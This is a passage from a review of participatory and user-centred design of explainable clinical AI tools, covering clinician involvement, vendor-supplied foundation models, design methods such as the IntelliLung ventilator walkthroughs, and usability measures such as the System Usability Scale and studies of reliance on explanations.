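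Clinicians helped identify the variables the model should use in six studies, on subjects including sleep staging, rehabilitation and the checking of feeding tubes in radiology. Participants commented on the data in many more studies, about 19 by the review's references. They pointed out incomplete or unreliable records, wrong inputs, inconsistent coding and a lack of diversity among the patients. In one project, therapists annotated the data themselves. Even so, Rambach and colleagues conclude that few projects worked on data quality with their participants. Participants may report a bad database field without anyone repairing it or leaving it out of the model.

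Clinicians had more influence over explanations. In about a dozen studies they helped to create or revise explanatory displays, and in others the researchers asked them what they would need to see. Mostly they reacted to prototypes, while developers chose the models and algorithms. Rambach and colleagues see this as an unequal distribution of power. Nurses may well have views on some decisions about the model, such as which errors are most important to avoid and how much accuracy to give up for readable explanations, though they have little to say about the architecture of a neural network.

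Lack of time was a common obstacle, and clinical schedules or other organisational constraints limited involvement in about 16 studies. Some teams responded with shorter sessions or let people give feedback when it suited them, and five provided payment or protected working time. Clinicians' doubts about AI and tensions between professions were also obstacles. One team held separate walkthroughs for physicians and nurses so that hierarchy would distort their answers less. Fairness rarely came up, and participants in only four studies directly raised concerns such as uneven performance across patient groups or excessive reliance on the tool's advice.

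The studies nevertheless reported many benefits. Clinicians supplied requirements that developers had not known about and helped fit tools to existing work. Repeated testing made tools easier to use and interpret, and in some projects involvement seemed to build trust. In nine studies, mismatches between developers' assumptions and clinical reasoning led to changes in the system's logic or interface.

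It is much harder to say how these tools would have turned out without the clinicians. Rambach and colleagues mention no study that compared a tool designed with clinicians against one designed without them. A third prototype may be better than the first because of what clinicians said, or because the designers had two more attempts. Rambach and colleagues call most of the publications descriptive or conceptual and ask for comparative research. They did not grade the publications' quality. None of the studies gave systematic evidence from routine care, and in four of them several authors had substantial ties to the company behind the tool.

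In an earlier review, *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022) found 24 articles in which developers described designing a working tool and getting some feedback from clinicians. Twelve reported feedback only after the design work they described was complete. In seven others, developers consulted users twice, and in five, three or more times. In nine of the 24, developers spoke to users before designing anything.

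These figures could be wrong in either direction. Tulk Jesso and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have talked to clinicians without reporting it. But the review also excluded articles that reported no feedback from users, so developers of clinical AI as a whole may consult users less than the 24 articles suggest. The reviewers suspect that consultation comes late because developers start with an algorithm and then look for an important medical problem to apply it to. They call such problems "worthy nails" for the developers' hammer. Clinicians who are consulted after the problem has been chosen can improve the tool, but they can hardly tell the team that it chose the wrong problem.

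### After release

Some faults appear only when people use a system on their own data and under their own time pressure. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that clients want an explanation when an output surprises them. Clients of one system that listed leading medical researchers complained when names they expected were missing, which could happen when the software wrongly merged people's records. A good explanation helps to separate "model mistakes versus decision disagreements", as one interviewee put it, so that people can tell whether the system needs repair or the user may need to reconsider.

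Someone has to receive the complaint and understand it. One client moved responsibility for its model from data scientists to IT staff with little experience of AI. For medical tools, further obligations after release include version control, incident handling and change control, according to Si and colleagues. Even a small correction therefore takes staff time, which the project needs to budget for from the start.

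Si and colleagues cite CanRisk, an online tool that estimates a person's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, as an example of neglected involvement. *Exploring the barriers to and facilitators of implementing CanRisk in primary care* (2023) reports that the tool takes about 15 minutes to complete, while a UK primary-care appointment lasts about ten. Staff also needed time to discuss the result with the patient, and they struggled to draw the required family tree in unfamiliar software. Si and colleagues suggest that earlier and more intensive engagement might have reduced these problems.

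Clinicians had complained about much the same thing for years. In *Use of the BOADICEA Web Application in clinical practice* (2017), a survey about an earlier web tool for the same task, 62% of respondents said entering the data took too long. *Evaluating clinician acceptability of the prototype CanRisk tool* (2020) tested CanRisk before its release. Some primary-care staff praised its simplicity, but others found it confusing, particularly the detailed family histories. One practice nurse worried that guesses about relatives could put a patient in too high a risk category.

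Clinicians raised the problem with CanRisk early, and it was still there after release, probably because it was hard to solve by changing the screen. The developers could simplify the form and add prompts, as staff requested, but the risk calculation uses family history, so the model would lose information if they removed those questions. Patients could perhaps enter their family history at home before the appointment, but that would change how a practice organises its care, which the website's developers can't decide alone.

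### When the model comes from a vendor

A team that trains its own model can reopen any of these decisions if it is willing to pay for the changes. But a hospital or school may instead buy access to a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that a technology company has trained for many different uses. The buyer had no part in choosing the training data and cannot have the model retrained if a nurse finds a gap in it.

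Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call this limit the "participatory ceiling". ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) They reviewed the main ways developers had sought outside input: paying raters to pick the better of two answers, having members of the public vote on rules for a model's behaviour, and having outside experts search for weaknesses. Nearly all of this was consultation. The AI company Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a model, then kept those with broad agreement and dropped the more controversial ones.

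Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling on participation. Companies have little incentive to share control, and people have to discuss a model in the abstract when it is meant to work everywhere. A charity or government that owned the model would still face the second problem. In their example, a high-school teacher can be asked to rank "being respectful" against "conveying clear intentions" as values for a model, but could say far more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in their own classroom.

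Suresh and colleagues therefore propose moving most participation to two layers above the foundation. In the "subfloor", organisations from one field share data, tests and rules. At the "surface", people at a particular site make decisions about a particular tool. Suppose clinics want software that transcribes consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A single clinic would rarely have enough recordings to test it, but patient organisations could pool recordings of accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and check it for errors that would harm their members. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use the tool and how people could opt out. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an adapted model inherits the limitations of the one underneath.

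Buying a model can also restrict the choice of explanations. If the vendor provides only the model's outputs, the buyer can't use methods that examine the model's internal workings. A language model can generate reasons for its answer, but these, like post hoc explanations, can misdescribe the model, and users who test a prototype can't check whether they do.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of what local experts can still influence. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside a three-person team at a US university that was adapting a large language model to advise lecturers on teaching, with help from the university's teaching consultants. The team wanted examples of good advice, but recording real consultations would have threatened the trust they depend on. Instead, 18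 paid experts typed answers to a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 dialogues.

That was too few to train on, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style. It had no time to check them directly and looked only at the trained model's output. The model therefore learned from the experts mostly through synthetic imitations of their work.

The experts had a more direct influence on the criteria for judging the chatbot. In three workshops, each with two experts, they revised the developers' draft of the criteria, which a second language model then used to score the chatbot's answers. The experts sometimes disagreed with its scores and tried to improve the wording, but they made only minor edits because the setup did not let them see how a change would affect the scoring. When the team later asked experts to rate whole conversations themselves, they found this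 so tedious that the developers took it over. Some experts also worried about giving away their expertise as training data. This was a single project, and the experts worked for the same institution as the developers. They might be less willing to help an outside vendor.

Written instructions are the easiest thing for a buyer to change. A hospital could tell a language model to follow local policy, or to mention missing laboratory results before giving its reasons. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reviews studies in which such instructions adapted models to particular fields, policies and styles of interaction. Other studies it covers found that models follow some rules more reliably than others, and tend to stop following them when the text is long or the instructions conflict. If nurses ask for a rule and the developers add it, someone still has to test whether it changes the output.

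The results of such a test may not last, either. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how models' behaviour changes between versions, so that developers have to adapt their instructions. An explanation that nurses approved in March could read differently after the vendor's update in June, even though nobody at the hospital has changed it. The hospital can partly protect itself by keeping the test cases and criteria its staff helped to write, and using them to check each new version before accepting it.

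## How are people's needs turned into an explanation design?

A nurse might say that she has eight patients, that the last three alerts were false, and that she needs to know whom to check first. Few nurses would ask for feature importance or a counterfactual, so the design team has to work out from remarks like these which explanation to show and on which screen. Most teams combine several of the methods below.

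| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation and interviews | Time with people at work | A description of the work and the moments when someone needs a reason | People describe the official procedure, or behave differently when watched |
| Scenario-based design | That description | Short stories about someone using the system | Tidy stories leave out the awkward cases |
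| Question-driven design | A clear task for the AI | Users' questions, each matched to an explanation method | People can't ask about problems they have never met |
| Co-design workshop | Users, designers and a shared task | Requirements and rough designs chosen by the group | Confident people dominate, and popular ideas may not work |
| Prototype | A few explanations worth trying | Reactions before anyone writes code | People comment on what they see and seldom on what is missing |
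| Think-aloud test or walkthrough | A prototype and some realistic tasks | Places where people hesitate or misunderstand | Nothing is at stake, so people may read more carefully than usual |

### Observation, interviews and scenarios

A researcher might observe the work by following a nurse for a shift and noting when the nurse opens a chart, who interrupts them, and what they do when a reading looks wrong. An interview afterwards can reveal what an observer can't see, such as why the nurse ignored an alarm. Teams need both because people in interviews forget to mention what they do by habit.

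Orange, the French telecoms company, advises designers to find out at this stage who will receive an explanation, during which activity and for what purpose. In one of its examples, software recommends an offer for a customer service agent to make to a customer. The agent may need only two or three of the factors behind the recommendation, even if the model used many more.

It is hard to know in advance what to look for. *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems with Users in Mind* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 84 publications that identified more than 900 factors in medical decisions, relating to patients, physicians, their peers, families, treatments and institutions. Researchers cannot watch for all of these during a shift, so they have to choose, and whatever they overlook will probably be missing from the design too.

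In scenario-based design, the team turns what it has learned into short stories. Suppose a nurse with six patients gets an alert at 3 a.m. about a man who looks well. The main reason on the screen is a high lactate level, but the laboratory measured it yesterday. The nurse has to decide whether to call a doctor. The team can see from this story that the alert has to show the age of each reading, which it might never have realized from a general requirement that the alert be "transparent". Nurses can say whether the situation is realistic, and engineers can say whether the system stores the time of each measurement.

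At least one scenario should contain a wrong prediction with plausible reasons. Scenarios in which the model is always right favour persuasive explanations, since nothing bad happens to a nurse who believes them.

### Starting from users' questions

Engineers can choose from hundreds of explanation methods, but often choose the ones they have heard of. A data scientist complained to researchers at IBM that everyone talks about LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of calculating how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers' paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), proposes starting from what users want to ask.

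The idea comes from Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, who argued that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the question someone has. They interviewed 20 designers working on 16 AI products and compiled a bank of common questions, which now has 50 questions in nine categories. The later process has four steps:

1. Collect questions. Designers agree with users on what the AI will do, then ask what it would have to answer to be useful and trustworthy. For each question, they also ask why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like.
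2. Group the questions. Designers sort them into categories and decide which to address first, either by counting them or by a team vote. They analyse people's reasons separately, because two people can ask the same thing for different reasons.
3. Match questions to methods. Designers and engineers work through a guide that pairs each category with candidates. A "why?" question might call for feature importance, rules or similar cases, and a question about how to get a different result calls for a counterfactual.
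4. Design and test. The team builds a prototype, checks it against the reasons people gave in the first step, and revises it.

Liao and colleagues tried this on a system that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each and collected 54 questions. All nine participants asked why a patient was at risk. Six asked what they could do about it, five asked about the training data, and four asked about the model's performance.

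When participants asked about performance, they wanted to know things like which patients the model works worse for. None of their questions mentioned a standard measure of accuracy. The engineers doubted that they could describe the model's limits in general terms that would be reliable and useful, so the team decided to show how uncertain each prediction was. This is a reasonable substitute, but it may not show which patients the model works worse for, because a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of patient it has rarely seen.

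The first attempt to answer "what can I do about it?" failed. An algorithm looked for the inputs that would lower the predicted risk most if they changed, but its suggestions included past emergency visits, which a doctor can't undo, and mood disorders. One participant had already asked in the interviews for suggestions that were plausible and affordable to act on, saying, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody can change. With help from health care experts, the team linked each remaining feature to something a doctor could do. For example, they linked "pneumonia risk" to information about a vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" to support programmes.

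The experts' contribution was essential here. That a vaccine protects against pneumonia is medical knowledge, and it had to come from people.

The second step is a weak point because the team ranked categories by the number of questions in them, which gives articulate people more weight. One participant with long experience of AI asked 12 of the 54 questions, while the quietest asked three. A question that only one person thinks of may still be the most important. The team had also chosen a neural network before the interviews, which left only post hoc explanations.

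For teams that can't reach many users, Liao and colleagues suggest going through the question bank with a few of them, or having the team pick the applicable questions itself. The second option is better than nothing, but it leaves developers guessing what users need. Liao and colleagues published an early prototype but kept the final system confidential, and they did not compare their process with another way of designing explanations. The case therefore shows that a team can carry out the process and catch a bad design early, but it doesn't show that the process improved the finished product.

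### Doing the job before designing the tool

People can answer questions about a familiar task, but an AI system may give them a new one. Someone who used to mark exams may now have to supervise a machine that marks them, and may not know what that is like. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) therefore had people try the new task first.

Four workshops had three participants each, all with experience marking tests in psychology or computer science. Each workshop had two sessions of two hours. In the first, participants received sample solutions and 82 student answers that a language model had already marked. They had 20 minutes to check the marks, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They then reflected individually, with guiding questions, before the group sorted their notes into related clusters to make an affinity diagram. These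 clusters became the requirements. In the second session, participants thought of solutions individually, discussed them, and built a paper mock-up of their ideal screen.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One said afterwards that the layout had made them fall back into "old habits of grading exams". These participants concluded that it made more sense to look at selected answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those of students who had narrowly failed.

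Trying to check 82 answers changed what they designed. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it would tempt people to mark everything again. One of those groups also separated finding errors from correcting them. Other ideas included filters for borderline cases, the AI's confidence in its marks, and reminders to finish after a certain time. In an ordinary interview, the same people might well have asked for the accept button, since it seems an obvious feature to someone who hasn't tried the task.

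Workshops can produce ideas that should not be built. One group wanted an AI penguin that dances when a student gives a good answer, and another added a chatbot with a human name. Faas and colleagues note that people may enjoy a human-like AI and rely on it too much. A third group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny student answers, which its members thought would be extremely motivating. The students whose answers were shared might have disagreed, and although several participants were students themselves, they attended the workshops as markers.

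Nobody tested the paper designs, so it is unknown whether they would help people catch more errors. Twenty minutes is also too short to learn what a marker needs after a month in the job. In the computer science workshops, the same language model wrote the "student" answers and marked them, so the mistakes participants saw may differ from those a real class would make.

### Prototypes, think-aloud tests and walkthroughs

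A paper prototype is a set of sketched screens that a researcher swaps by hand as the user "clicks". A clickable prototype links the screens on a computer but usually has no working model behind it. Paper is quicker to change and suits early questions about which explanations to include. People need something closer to the real screen to say whether the details are legible or where they would click next.

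In a think-aloud test, one person attempts a realistic task while saying what they are thinking. The researcher notes wrong turns and misreadings and tries not to help. If a nurse looks at a bar labelled "heart rate +0.14" and says the heart rate has gone up, the team has found a misreading that it would probably have missed by asking "was this clear?"

In a walkthrough, a moderator takes a person or a group through the screens in a fixed order and asks questions about each. The moderator can collect several busy clinicians' opinions in one meeting. But the moderator points people to the explanation, so the session can't show whether they would have opened it on their own.

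The results of both methods depend on what the prototype contains. For example, the search bar on Mansi and colleagues' mock screen may have prompted some of their participants' requests. Teams can guard against this if they first ask people what they would need, before showing them anything, and then try two or more versions of the prototype.

Laboratory tests also miss changes that take time. Orange recommends following real use over long periods, for example to see how explanations affect users' trust.

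### Guidelines and frameworks

Published design advice is plentiful, but it may not save a team much of this work. *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 330 principles in 35 papers. *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces* (Jung, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) extracted 240 recommendations from 47 articles and condensed them to 64. The reviewers had inferred 153 of the 240 themselves from what the articles reported. They concluded that the literature could raise designers' awareness but offered no specific recommendations that a team building a clinical system could implement directly.

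This is a little disappointing but not surprising, since needs vary so much with role and task. Hughes and colleagues therefore define human-centred XAI as a design process rather than a technique.

There are many frameworks for the process as well. A scoping review of 73 papers on human-centred XAI frameworks examined how they support different stages of design, and offers guiding questions for choosing one at each stage. Prince, Mirsky and colleagues (2025), in *Current state and promise of user-centered design to harness explainable AI*, compare three that could suit tools for treating brain tumours:

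- Design thinking is a general five-stage method popularised by Stanford's design school. It encourages creative ideas but may overlook technical constraints.
- The nested model comes from research on data visualisation. It is more systematic, and more complex to apply.
- INTRPRT is a set of guidelines for medical imaging that asks developers to gather evidence about users while they develop the model. Arranging to test with those users can be difficult.

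Prince and colleagues suggest choosing a framework partly by practical matters such as team size and how often the team meets. For the narrower task of choosing explanations, Schuler and colleagues have pretested a questionnaire based on users' needs and the system's characteristics. It might help a team shortlist explanations faster, but the team would still have to try them out.

### One design from start to finish

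IntelliLung is an EU-funded project to develop an AI system that recommends settings for ventilators, the machines that help intensive-care patients breathe. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of designing the system's explanations. The team did not tie the design to a particular algorithm, which kept their options open but meant they could end up with an explanation that the eventual model can't supply.

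The researchers followed ISO 9241-210 and began with the context of use. The system would run on a tablet beside the ventilator's own monitor, and its main users would be resident physicians and nurses with authority to change the settings. When asked about requirements, users disagreed about how important explanations were. The researchers then put rough mock-ups of 17 explanation concepts into a questionnaire and let users choose.

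Users chose five explanation elements. They wanted the system's level of certainty and a warning about highly unusual input values to appear next to the recommendation. The other three went on a second screen for people who want more detail: a list of the inputs available to the system, feature importance, and simplified rules that approximate how the system reached its recommendation.

The researchers built a clickable prototype with realistic variable names, invented patient data and very little colour, so that people would discuss the explanations rather than the styling. They drew two or three versions of each explanation on the second screen. The simplest list of inputs showed only whether each value was available. Another version added the values, and the most detailed also gave the time of each measurement.

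Four physicians and four nurses from one German university hospital then took part in separate walkthroughs. Participants silently looked at each explanation on the second screen, discussed it, answered questions as a group, and picked a version. Each person then rated the chosen version on how easy it was to understand, how well it suited everyday clinical work, and how appealing it looked.

| Explanation | Physicians | Nurses |
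|---|---|---|
| Certainty and input warning (first screen) | Liked them | Liked them |
| Available inputs | Chose the most detailed version and found it suitable | Chose the simplest version and were mostly neutral or negative about its suitability |
| Feature importance | Chose the top seven inputs and mostly found them suitable | Chose the same version, mostly understood it, but tended to find it unsuitable |
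| Simplified rules | All four found them unsuitable | Did not see them |

The nurses could read feature importance but doubted that anyone would use it on the ward. One physician had a similar doubt and asked what consequences to draw from feature importance. Jung and colleagues suggest that suitability for the job should be a main aim of the design, alongside clarity and looks.

Users had picked the simplified rules as one of their five explanations from the 17, but the physicians unanimously wanted the rules removed. They worried that the rules would make the model look simpler than it is, and that less experienced users might learn medical rules that nobody had validated. One warned of "false security". Yet most physicians rated the rules as understandable and visually appealing. In a questionnaire, people can easily vote for a mock-up of an explanation whose risks become clear only when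 people discuss it.

Jung and colleagues kept the two levels because both professions could find what they wanted in them. They advise against putting anything important only on the second screen, because nurses will probably not open it. The next version should show the least detailed form of each explanation by default.

### What eight people can show

Four people are enough to find many of the faults in a prototype. If a label would confuse 30% of nurses, the chance that it confuses at least one of four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. For a label that would confuse 10% of nurses, the chance is only 34%. These figures assume that the nurses are a random sample and react independently. Neither assumption holds for the IntelliLung nurses, who were recruited through an interested colleague on one ward and discussed the screens together.

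Four people are too few to establish what nurses in general prefer, and the contrast between the two professions has several possible causes. The physicians belonged to a research group involved in the project and had taken part in earlier stages of the design. The nurses had never seen the system, mostly had little experience with AI-based tools, and received a longer introduction and a slightly altered prototype. Their preference for less detail could come from the pace of nursing work, from unfamiliarity, or from both. Jung and colleagues acknowledge these limits and cite other research in which nurses wanted concise explanations, which makes a real difference between the professions more plausible. A better test would include physicians who are new to the project and nurses who know it well.

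Choosing by preference also has a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them make good decisions. Nobody in the walkthroughs had to set a ventilator or spot a bad recommendation. Jung and colleagues point to earlier intensive-care studies suggesting that clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not match how they use it or how it influences them.

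An explanation that users rejected at the start might therefore have worked better than one they chose. This may be true of counterfactuals, which neither group wanted to add, although clinicians in another study that Jung and colleagues cite viewed them favourably. A project with enough time could keep one or two unpopular explanations until it can test them on realistic cases, including some where the AI is wrong.

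### When participants know little about AI

Someone who has never used an AI system will struggle to say what it should explain. Liao and colleagues therefore first asked participants how they usually judge a patient's risk and what they do to prevent an unplanned admission. Then they asked how an AI system might help, and finally what participants would want to ask it. They gave a general description of what AI predictions can do to participants who needed one. For a system that is too unfamiliar to imagine, they suggest starting from a scenario or a rough prototype.

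An introduction can also bias participants' answers. If the moderator explains AI with a feature importance chart, some participants will later ask for one. Showing several kinds of explanation and at least one wrong prediction is safer.

Technical vocabulary can confuse users even when a team is careful. The IntelliLung researchers renamed feature importance "parameter importance" because clinicians don't normally use "feature" in that sense. But they kept the label "outlier warning" for unusual inputs. The physicians pointed out that a clinical outlier is an abnormal value in a patient, and proposed "input warning" instead. Developers would have read the original label correctly, so they are poor judges of whether clinicians will understand it.

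Asking participants to use an explanation is a better check than asking whether they understand it. Jung and colleagues asked which parameter had an importance of 80% and where to click to see more parameters. Both groups answered correctly, but collectively, so one quick reader could have answered for everybody. Having each person write down an answer first would take only a minute longer.

### When some participants outrank others

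A nurse may hesitate to contradict a physician in front of colleagues. Jung and colleagues held separate sessions partly for this reason, and that is probably the simplest remedy. If a team has to mix ranks, it can ask participants to write down their own experiences and ideas before the group discusses them, as the oversight workshops did, so that junior people have something on paper before senior people speak.

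Individual ratings help too, but a group discussion beforehand can influence them. The IntelliLung participants gave their ratings after the group had debated each explanation and chosen a version, so some of the scores may reflect what the group had just agreed. Collecting ratings before and after the discussion would show how much they changed.

Holding separate sessions did not entirely remove the physicians' influence over the nurses. The physicians went first and objected so strongly to the simplified rules that the researchers never showed the rules to the nurses. This decision is defensible, since the nurses' approval would not make a misleading explanation safe. But the researchers missed a chance to test the physicians' fear that some users would draw false conclusions from the rules. Showing both groups the same material would have avoided the problem with little extra effort.

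Someone also has to reconcile the groups' preferences. When there is nothing to warn about, the physicians wanted a line of text saying so, while the nurses wanted the space left empty. A separate setting for each profession could solve that. The nurses also asked to be able to correct wrong input values by hand, which is harder to accommodate because a correction would change the recommendation for everyone treating the patient. Jung and colleagues propose testing how each group reacts to the version of the warning it did not prefer. For now, the researchers consult the groups but decide themselves what goes into the next prototype, so the project is user-centred design rather than co-design.

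## How is the usability of an explanation measured?

The IntelliLung clinicians' ratings helped the team choose among its own prototypes. To find out whether a whole system is easier to use than most others, researchers need a questionnaire that many other teams have used. They usually choose the System Usability Scale (SUS), which dates from 1986.

### Ten statements and a score out of 100

A person tries the system and then rates their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists the statements, a few slightly shortened, with the answers of an invented nurse who has just tried a sepsis alert.

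| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I think that I would like to use this system frequently | 3 | 2 |
| 2. I found the system unnecessarily complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. I thought the system was easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need a technical person's support to use this system | 1 | 4 |
| 5. I found the various functions were well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6. I thought there was too much inconsistency | 2 | 3 |
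| 7. Most people would learn to use this system very quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. I found the system very cumbersome to use | 3 | 2 |
| 9. I felt very confident using the system | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I needed to learn a lot before I could get going | 2 | 3 |

The odd-numbered statements are favourable, so the researcher subtracts 1 from each answer. The even-numbered ones are complaints, so the researcher subtracts each answer from 5. Every statement then earns between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 turns a maximum of 40 into a maximum of 100:

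SUS = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

The nurse's answers to the odd-numbered items add up to 20, and those to the even-numbered items add up to 12. That gives (20 − 5) + (25 − 12) = 28 points, which is multiplied by 2.5 for a score of 70.

The usual benchmark on the System Usability Scale is 68. *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2022) traces it to data from 446 studies and about 5,000 individual responses, with a standard deviation of 12.5. The nurse's score of 70 for the alert is therefore slightly better than average. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, points out that half of products score above 68 and half below, so a score of 70 should not be read as a percentage.

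Hyzy and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark of 68 suits health software. The 117 scores they collected for 114 health apps averaged 76.6, but fitness apps made up more than half of the sample and averaged 83.3. Without them, the average was 68.05. First-aid apps averaged only 61.3. A team would do better to compare its system's score with those of similar products, and to use 68 as a rough guide if no such scores exist.

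### Why five answers can't settle a score

*Development of an Intervention Targeting Multiple Health Behaviors Among High School Students* reports the usability scores that five people gave a health app: 47.5, 55, 70, 75 and 77.5. Their average is 65, although the paper reports 66.6. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true averages reasonably compatible with these scores, runs from about 49 to 81, so the app could be far worse than the average product or clearly better.

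The same five people gave much more useful information about what was wrong. Four agreed that the app was unnecessarily complex and the fifth was neutral, but all five disagreed that they had to learn a lot before they could start. A developer should therefore look for clutter rather than write a longer manual. The questionnaire doesn't show which screen is cluttered, so someone still has to watch people use the app. As with the IntelliLung prototype, a handful of people can reveal common faults, but a stable average requires many more.

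Small samples cause a further problem near the top of the scale. Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting*, imagine three users who score a product at 97.5 and two who score it at 80. The standard confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 102.4, although nobody can score above 100. Cutting it off at 100 makes the result look more certain than it is. By their calculation, a more accurate interval would run from 70 to 100, so a product that seemed excellent might be close to average. They recommend statistical methods better suited to ten or fewer answers, and they note that users tend to give high scores to a prototype that promises to solve a nagging problem. Samples this small are normal. The health app scores that Hyzy and colleagues collected came from an average of six people each, and some came from two.

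Even a precise SUS score is a poor measure of an explanation's usability. None of the ten statements is about explanations, and the people Mansi and colleagues interviewed didn't separate the explanation from the rest of the system. The SUS also records how usable people feel the system is, which covers only part of ISO's definition. If a persuasive but wrong list of reasons leads a nurse to agree with statement 9, the score goes up.

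### Measures made for explanations

Researchers who want to know about the explanation itself have several other things to measure.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear or helpful the explanation is | People may like an explanation that misleads them |
| Perceived understanding | Agreement with a statement such as "I understand how the model works" | They may be mistaken |
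| Tested understanding | People predict what the model will do with a new case | They may never study explanations this closely at work |
| Time | Seconds or minutes per decision | A quick decision may mean that nobody read the explanation |
| Decision accuracy | The share of final decisions that are correct | People may be copying an accurate model |
| Appropriate reliance | How often people follow correct advice, and separately how often they overrule wrong advice | The mix of cases may differ from real work |

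Many studies also measure trust, either by ratings or by the share of cases in which people agree with the AI. Agreement is a poor measure of appropriate reliance because it also counts cases in which people follow bad advice.

A satisfaction question takes a minute to write, but to measure appropriate reliance, researchers need realistic cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. Researchers prefer ratings, probably in part because ratings take less work and tend to come out well.

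In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. They classified 22 as measuring whether participants said they understood and 25 as testing whether they did. Only nine did both, so few of the papers can show where the same people's reported and tested understanding differ.

### The explanation people preferred was worse at exposing errors

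*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave the early demonstration that these measures can disagree. The study used a simulated AI that judged from photographs whether the fat in a meal exceeded a given percentage, and was right three times out of four. Its explanations showed either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

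In the first experiment, 183 online participants saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, an easier-to-run substitute for the real one. In the second experiment, 102 other participants judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, half of which were photographs and half ingredient lists.

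| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed, so a designer relying on the proxy task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what people prefer when making decisions. Asking the people who made the decisions wouldn't have helped much either. They preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and found it more helpful, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. Because every question had only two possible answers, the last two rows also measure appropriate reliance.

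Those rows also imply that people agreed with the AI about 74% of the time with ingredient lists and 68% with photographs. A researcher who measured success by agreement would have chosen the lists.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people who were busy making decisions accepted the recommendation instead. People in the proxy task couldn't avoid the effort and liked the lists less. This account fits the results, although the experiments didn't measure how closely anyone read.

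Explanations did help overall, raising accuracy from 68% with the AI's recommendation alone to 74%. But someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75%, so the people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone. Without the AI, participants scored 46%, about as well as a coin toss, so they had little knowledge to check its recommendations against. A nurse judging a sepsis alert has much more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with the same main results, so the divergence is unlikely to be due to chance, but experiments using photographs of meals don't show how large it would be on a hospital ward.

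Buçinca and colleagues also ran a think-aloud test with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who made the same decisions while describing their thoughts. Eight preferred the photographs, as people in the proxy task had. The researchers think that talking about the explanations made participants study them more closely than they otherwise would have, though the students may also have differed from the online participants in other ways. Think-aloud tests are still a good way to catch a misread label, but they may not reliably show whether a busy user will read the explanation at all.

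### A rise in understanding that nobody tested

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave a large language model charts produced by explanation methods and had it write accompanying text in plain language, a popular remedy for charts that people can't read. In seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, 128 online participants rated the charts with and without the text, in an order that varied between participants.

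On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust in the prediction, also measured by a single statement, rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their gains were slightly larger. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which is encouraging if the gain is real, since they are the ones who need help.

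The ratings don't show whether people's understanding really improved, because nobody had to predict what a model would do with a new case, find an error or decide whether to follow a recommendation. Truss and colleagues say the text may have improved understanding or created an illusion of it, and they recommend measuring comprehension, error detection and reliance in high-stakes settings. Their statistical analysis linked almost all of the rise in trust to the rise in perceived understanding, but that link would hold equally if both were mistaken.

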